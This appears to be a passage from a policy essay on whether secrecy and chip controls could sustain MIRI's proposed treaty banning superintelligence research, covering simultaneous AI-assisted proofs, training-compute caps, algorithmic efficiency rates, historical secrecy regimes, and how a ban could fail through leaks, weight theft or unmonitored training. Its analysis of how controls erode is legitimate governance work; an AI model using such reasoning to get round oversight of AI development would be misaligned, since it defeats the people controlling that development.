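The shared date is weak evidence of how far apart the discoveries were, because a laboratory with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish as soon as a rival does. OpenAI might have had its proof of VP ≠ VNP for an hour or for weeks. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that the two companies had also announced disproofs of another famous conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on the same day in October, and two such coincidences within a month are unlikely to be chance.

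A rumor persuaded OpenAI to commit large resources to one of these efforts, much as Hiroshima had persuaded Stalin. Its researchers heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions with a $1 million prize each. On September 1, 2026, they set their new internal model to work on the remaining ones, according to Axios. One problem asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down. The Next Web reports that about 10,000 copies of the model took 88 hours to prove that they can.

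The origin of that proof is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the problem for about a year, and Buckmaster announced results on closely related equations 12 hours before OpenAI announced its proof. He alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this, although the method for the full problem was similar. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid had already developed, which could explain the similarity without copying.

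Separate teams sometimes make the same discovery using the same AI system. Scientific American reports that two teams submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography on the same day in July 2026, and both credited the core ideas to OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. They learned of each other only because a student had contacts in both, according to UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*. Different models can also reach the same result. After an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in May 2026, an Anthropic researcher tried the company's Mythos model on the problem, knowing by then that it was within reach of an AI system. Zvi, in *AI #170*, reports that Mythos could also solve it, sometimes by the same argument and sometimes by another.

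A constant hazard rate fits this pattern poorly, because an idea that nobody could find in June may be available in July to everyone who subscribes to a new model. So far the evidence comes from problems that were already public and precisely stated. A laboratory's rivals often do not know which problem its secret solves, and the failures in machine-learning research suggest that this ignorance still protects the secret.

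## Can secrecy support an indefinite AI ban?

The most detailed proposal for a long ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its staff think that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join.

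The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must move it to a monitored facility. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and no country may fund, teach or publish such work. It allows people to keep using existing models.

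The treaty would have "unlimited duration", but Scher and colleagues want it to end once people can build superintelligence safely, which they think might take decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, also reject a permanent ban. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they guess that holding humanity at its present level forever would require draconian control over what people think and do. They would use a temporary ban to make people more intelligent through biotechnology, so that much smarter researchers could try to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

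Past secrecy regimes hid existing discoveries, whereas a research ban mainly tries to prevent new ones. A ban would still need secrecy, because staff at AI companies already know unpublished methods and researchers doing permitted work will sometimes find forbidden ones by accident. The draft would have each country set up a secure system for reporting and containing such accidents, and it cites the American rule that nuclear weapons information is classified from the moment it is created.

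The historical argument against an indefinite ban has four premises:

1. A lasting ban needs some knowledge to stay out of reach.
2. No secrecy regime has kept knowledge from capable rivals who wanted it for as long as the ban would have to last.
3. One escape is enough to defeat the ban.
4. Much of what the ban would have to hide is already public.

The first three are enough to conclude that the ban would eventually fail. If the fourth is also true, it would fail sooner.

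### Would controlling the chips be enough?

Chips are much easier to police than ideas. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty gives this as the reason for controlling AI mainly through hardware. If controlling chips were enough to enforce the ban, it would hardly matter how long technical secrets last.

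Scher and colleagues reply that algorithmic insights steadily reduce the computation needed for a given ability. They put the reduction at threefold a year. If computation needs fall by a factor of r each year, a hundredfold fall takes

t = ln(100) / ln(r)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. A hundredfold fall matters because it is the gap between the draft's two limits. Suppose that a certain model takes 10^24 FLOP to train when the ban begins. At a threefold fall each year, it takes 10^22 after 4.2 years, and anyone may then train it without permission. If the research ban made progress ten times slower, so that a threefold fall took a decade, this would take 42 years.

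The largest cluster that escapes monitoring, 16 H100s, can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At a more realistic half of that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take four years and one of 10^22 FLOP about two weeks.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP may not be dangerous. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous one would take, so MIRI set the limit low. Each tenfold increase in the computation required adds 2.1 years at the threefold pace and 21 years at a tenth of that pace. If a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP today, it would come within reach of unmonitored training after about 10 years at the faster pace or 105 years at the slower one.

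The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models, none newer than 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives that study's range as two- to sixfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a similar rate, 3.2-fold, for the cost of running open-weight models, excluding the effect of better hardware.

Some other recent estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho made a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He admitted that his guess might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and gets 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on the averaging method. Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*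 is much lower, at 1.6-fold for algorithms alone, with data and model size held fixed.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | Years to a hundredfold fall | Years if progress is ten times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, algorithms alone | 1.6-fold | 9.8 | 98 |
| Scher and colleagues, from the 2024 study | 3-fold | 4.2 | 42 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 | 20 |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16-fold | 1.7 | 17 |
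| MIRI, higher figure | 60-fold | 1.1 | 11 |

The highest figures probably overstate how fast a ban would erode. They measure how little computation a developer needs to match an ability that another model already has. That developer can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an older model's ability for about 3% of the computation. A ban has to prevent abilities that no model has yet, so developers would have no better model to learn from.

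A more serious doubt about all these numbers is that much of the progress they measure may have come from ever larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as runs get larger: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In the experiments, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much computation as the transformer in tiny runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much in runs 30 times as large. If larger runs did produce much of the measured progress, a cap on their size would stop part of it without any ban on research.

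That is the best argument for relying on chip control, but the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the draft's cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also points out that researchers with a fixed amount of computation might focus on getting more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do. A ban would give everyone outside the monitored facilities a reason to do the same.

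Governments could make chip control stricter by destroying chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which is plausible given ASML's long monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines. They decided against destruction because the world would lose the use of existing AI. Chip control could probably sustain a ban for some years, perhaps more than a decade. Over several decades, even slow improvement makes training possible on ordinary computers, so the first premise holds for a long ban but is doubtful for a short one.

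### If the great powers suppress the work together

Capable Europeans failed to make porcelain for about 133 years, but the longest well-dated modern secrets lasted only about 16 years against people able to find them. Those secrets protected one party's advantage over another, whereas under the MIRI treaty the United States and China would both be trying to stop the work. Far fewer people would be looking for the answer, which can delay a discovery, as Merton warned.

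In *Why a research ban?*, from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. They would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. If 99.9% of them stopped, five would continue. Even a group that small could matter, since two or three physicists designed a workable atomic bomb at Livermore and Australia's centrifuge team never had more than six people. The five would lack money and large computers, unless a government was secretly paying them.

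The spread of the hydrogen bomb shows that two holders can fail to keep a secret from determined governments, but it gives little evidence of how well secrecy would hold under a treaty that all those governments had signed. By 1955 both superpowers had the design and neither wanted it to spread, yet Britain, China and France all had it by 1968. The superpowers guarded the design separately while building more of the weapons themselves, and they did not jointly inspect anyone's laboratories.

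The treaty banning biological weapons is a closer precedent, and a less encouraging one for the ban. The Soviet Union signed it and then hid the scale of its program, Biopreparat, from Western governments for about 16 years. That treaty had no inspectors, whereas MIRI's draft provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, auditors inside high-risk organizations, and up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers, which makes sense because a defector exposed the Soviet program.

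Nobody has tested most of these methods on AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 candidates and says that some are not ready for use. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers for a secret program without anyone noticing, because there are so few of them. But a general ban would remove the warning sign that Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942, when papers on nuclear fission stopped appearing. If every AI researcher in the world has to stop publishing, missing papers would no longer point to a secret program.

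Enforcing the ban could reveal secrets. Officials would have to tell researchers which work is forbidden, and a precise list of forbidden methods would show which ideas experts expect to succeed. A similar hint reportedly put France on the right path to the hydrogen bomb. A vague list would give away less but would deter people from harmless research. For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft takes the safer approach of listing allowed methods instead.

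The evidence therefore supports the second premise well when rivals work against each other, but there is little evidence that it holds when they cooperate. The best precedent for cooperation is a treaty that one of its main parties cheated on.

### Does one escape end the ban?

The history of nuclear weapons seems to refute the third premise. Knowledge of how to make a bomb spread decades ago, yet only nine states have one, because the materials are hard to produce, other governments can often detect attempts to build one, and many capable states have chosen not to. Anyone who wanted to use a leaked AI insight would face similar obstacles, since they would still need chips, data and skilled people.

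Unlike bombs, software can be copied almost for free. This matters much more for a finished model than for an idea. Barnett points out that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Stealing the weights of a dangerous model is therefore like stealing a finished bomb, uranium included, rather than the design for one.

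Deleting such a model would not solve the problem, because a government could not prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves earlier versions. Barnett classifies the ways a ban could fail by how easily governments could reverse them. He thinks they could reverse weak enforcement or tampering with the monitoring equipment, but would have difficulty recovering if they lost track of the world's chips. He rates the discovery of new algorithms and the creation or release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

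MIRI therefore wants the ban in place before anyone trains a dangerous model. If governments manage that, a single leaked idea would shorten the ban but not end it. If they act after someone has trained such a model, the third premise is close to true.

How strict a ban has to be also depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Most people regard the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a success even though four nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, are outside it. Scher and colleagues think one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so in their view a ban that worked only as well as that treaty would end in catastrophe. The draft therefore allows countries to use sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against an AI project. Someone who thinks a single superintelligence would probably be manageable can accept a ban that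 sometimes fails, but also has less reason to want a ban.

### What the public already knows

Much of what a ban would have to hide, including the transformer and R1's training method, has already been published, and Scher and colleagues concede that the relevant know-how is widespread. They estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and no government could take that knowledge back.

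The draft does not require anyone to forget what they already know. The cap on training is meant to stop people from using that knowledge on a large scale, so the research ban has to prevent only new insights. This is a good answer to the fourth premise as it stands, because stopping a few thousand specialists from doing further research is far more feasible than making millions of people forget.

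But nobody knows how many new insights would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI able to do AI research and build smarter successors might be one breakthrough away, or five. Breakthroughs also arrive unevenly. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the threefold rate. Inspectors watching a slow, steady trend could lower the limits in time, but a jump of that size might give them no warning. Someone working from published research could make such a discovery independently, without any theft or leak.

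AI systems may help such a person. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that using existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. METR's pilot study found that models released since then are more useful for at least some of the work. The treaty would let people use any model that existed when it began, so the longer governments wait, the better the tools cheaters would have. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less once AI could do the research itself.

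A ban might become harder to break over time in one respect, because running a very large training project takes practice. David Luan, who led an AI laboratory at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. If the ban stops this work for a generation, those people will retire without successors, and some of their skill will be lost. The United States needed ten years to relearn how to make Fogbank, a warhead material. Judging by that case, the lost skill might add about a decade, but probably not a century, to the time someone would need to break the ban.

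### Who accepts which premise

Scher and colleagues accept the first premise, which is why they would ban research as well as large training runs. They also accept the third premise for finished models, and most of the fourth. They are cautious about the second. They hope the agreement would last as long as necessary, but say this may not be practical and that leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty.

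Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no secret lasts forever. This doesn't undermine their plan, which needs only enough time for biotechnology to produce much more intelligent people. But that could still take a long time. If the plan relies on genetically enhanced children, they would have to be born, grow up and train as researchers, which would take at least 25 years after the technology is ready.

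In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists many ways a pause could go wrong, and several fit the historical argument. Researchers might continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries. Algorithms and hardware might keep improving while large projects were paused, leading to explosive progress when the pause ended. In the extreme case, the pause would last until people could run superintelligence on consumer hardware, and nobody could govern it after that.

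Bostrom also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent, an outcome he calls a "permaban". When the agreed date arrived, leaders might prefer to wait a little longer and do the same at each new deadline, because the people in charge may always be healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades. Competition would normally prevent endless delay, so he worries about it most when a single international body controls the timing.

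An indefinite ban can outlast the secrecy that supported it if the people who have the knowledge choose not to use it. Sweden and Italy learned to build centrifuges and never made a bomb. Even if technical knowledge always gets out, that does not rule out a ban that lasts because governments and the public continue to want it.

Bostrom's own recommendation barely depends on secrecy. Considering only the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die each day, he usually favors pausing for months or a few years once developers can build human-level AI but before they release it widely. In the version he finds most attractive, the leading developer uses its lead for safety work and resumes when a competitor catches up. Secrets would need to last only as long as that lead, and AI laboratories have kept some of theirs for a year or more.

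### Ten, fifty and three hundred years

The table shows what bans of different lengths would require. The middle columns show how much algorithmic progress would have to slow to keep the total gain under a hundredfold. The last column uses the survival model to estimate the chance that an unpublished method stays secret if 5,000 people know it when the ban begins. The lower estimate uses Quist's rate of betrayal, treated as a yearly risk, and the higher one uses the rate at which the United States detected spies from about 1978 to 1988.

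| Length of ban | Slowdown needed if progress is now 3-fold a year | Slowdown needed if it is now 10-fold | Chance that 5,000 holders keep the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.4 times | 5 times | 61% to 89% |
| 50 years | 12 times | 25 times | 8% to 56% |
| 300 years | 72 times | 150 times | Under 1 in a million to 3% |

The last column leaves out independent invention, which would lower every figure. It also assumes a constant number of holders. Many would retire and die during a 50-year ban, but some people would always have to know the forbidden methods to recognize them during an inspection.

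A few modern secrets lasted about 16 years, so a ten-year ban is within the range of past experience. Progress would have to slow by a factor of two to five. That seems achievable if the large companies stopped spending billions of dollars on the work and publication became a crime. Even if one important method leaked, the chip controls would probably still hold.

Chip controls would also become harder to enforce over 50 years. By MIRI's figures, an H100 is 3 to 10 times as powerful as most home computers, so the largest unmonitored cluster equals roughly 50 to 160 home computers. If computation needs fell threefold every decade, a training run that needed the whole cluster at the start would fit on one home computer after 35 to 46 years. The authorities would then have to monitor what people did at home. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and say it would be wrong even if it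 were. For a 50-year ban to work, research would have to slow by more than the tenfold in the worked example, or a dangerous model would have to need far more computation than the draft's cap. Either is possible, but nobody can know in advance.

For a ban to last 300 years, the yearly gain would have to stay below about 1.6%, and the lowest estimate in the first table is 60%. The treaty would also have to survive changes of government and the collapse of some of its signatories. The 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles also had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.
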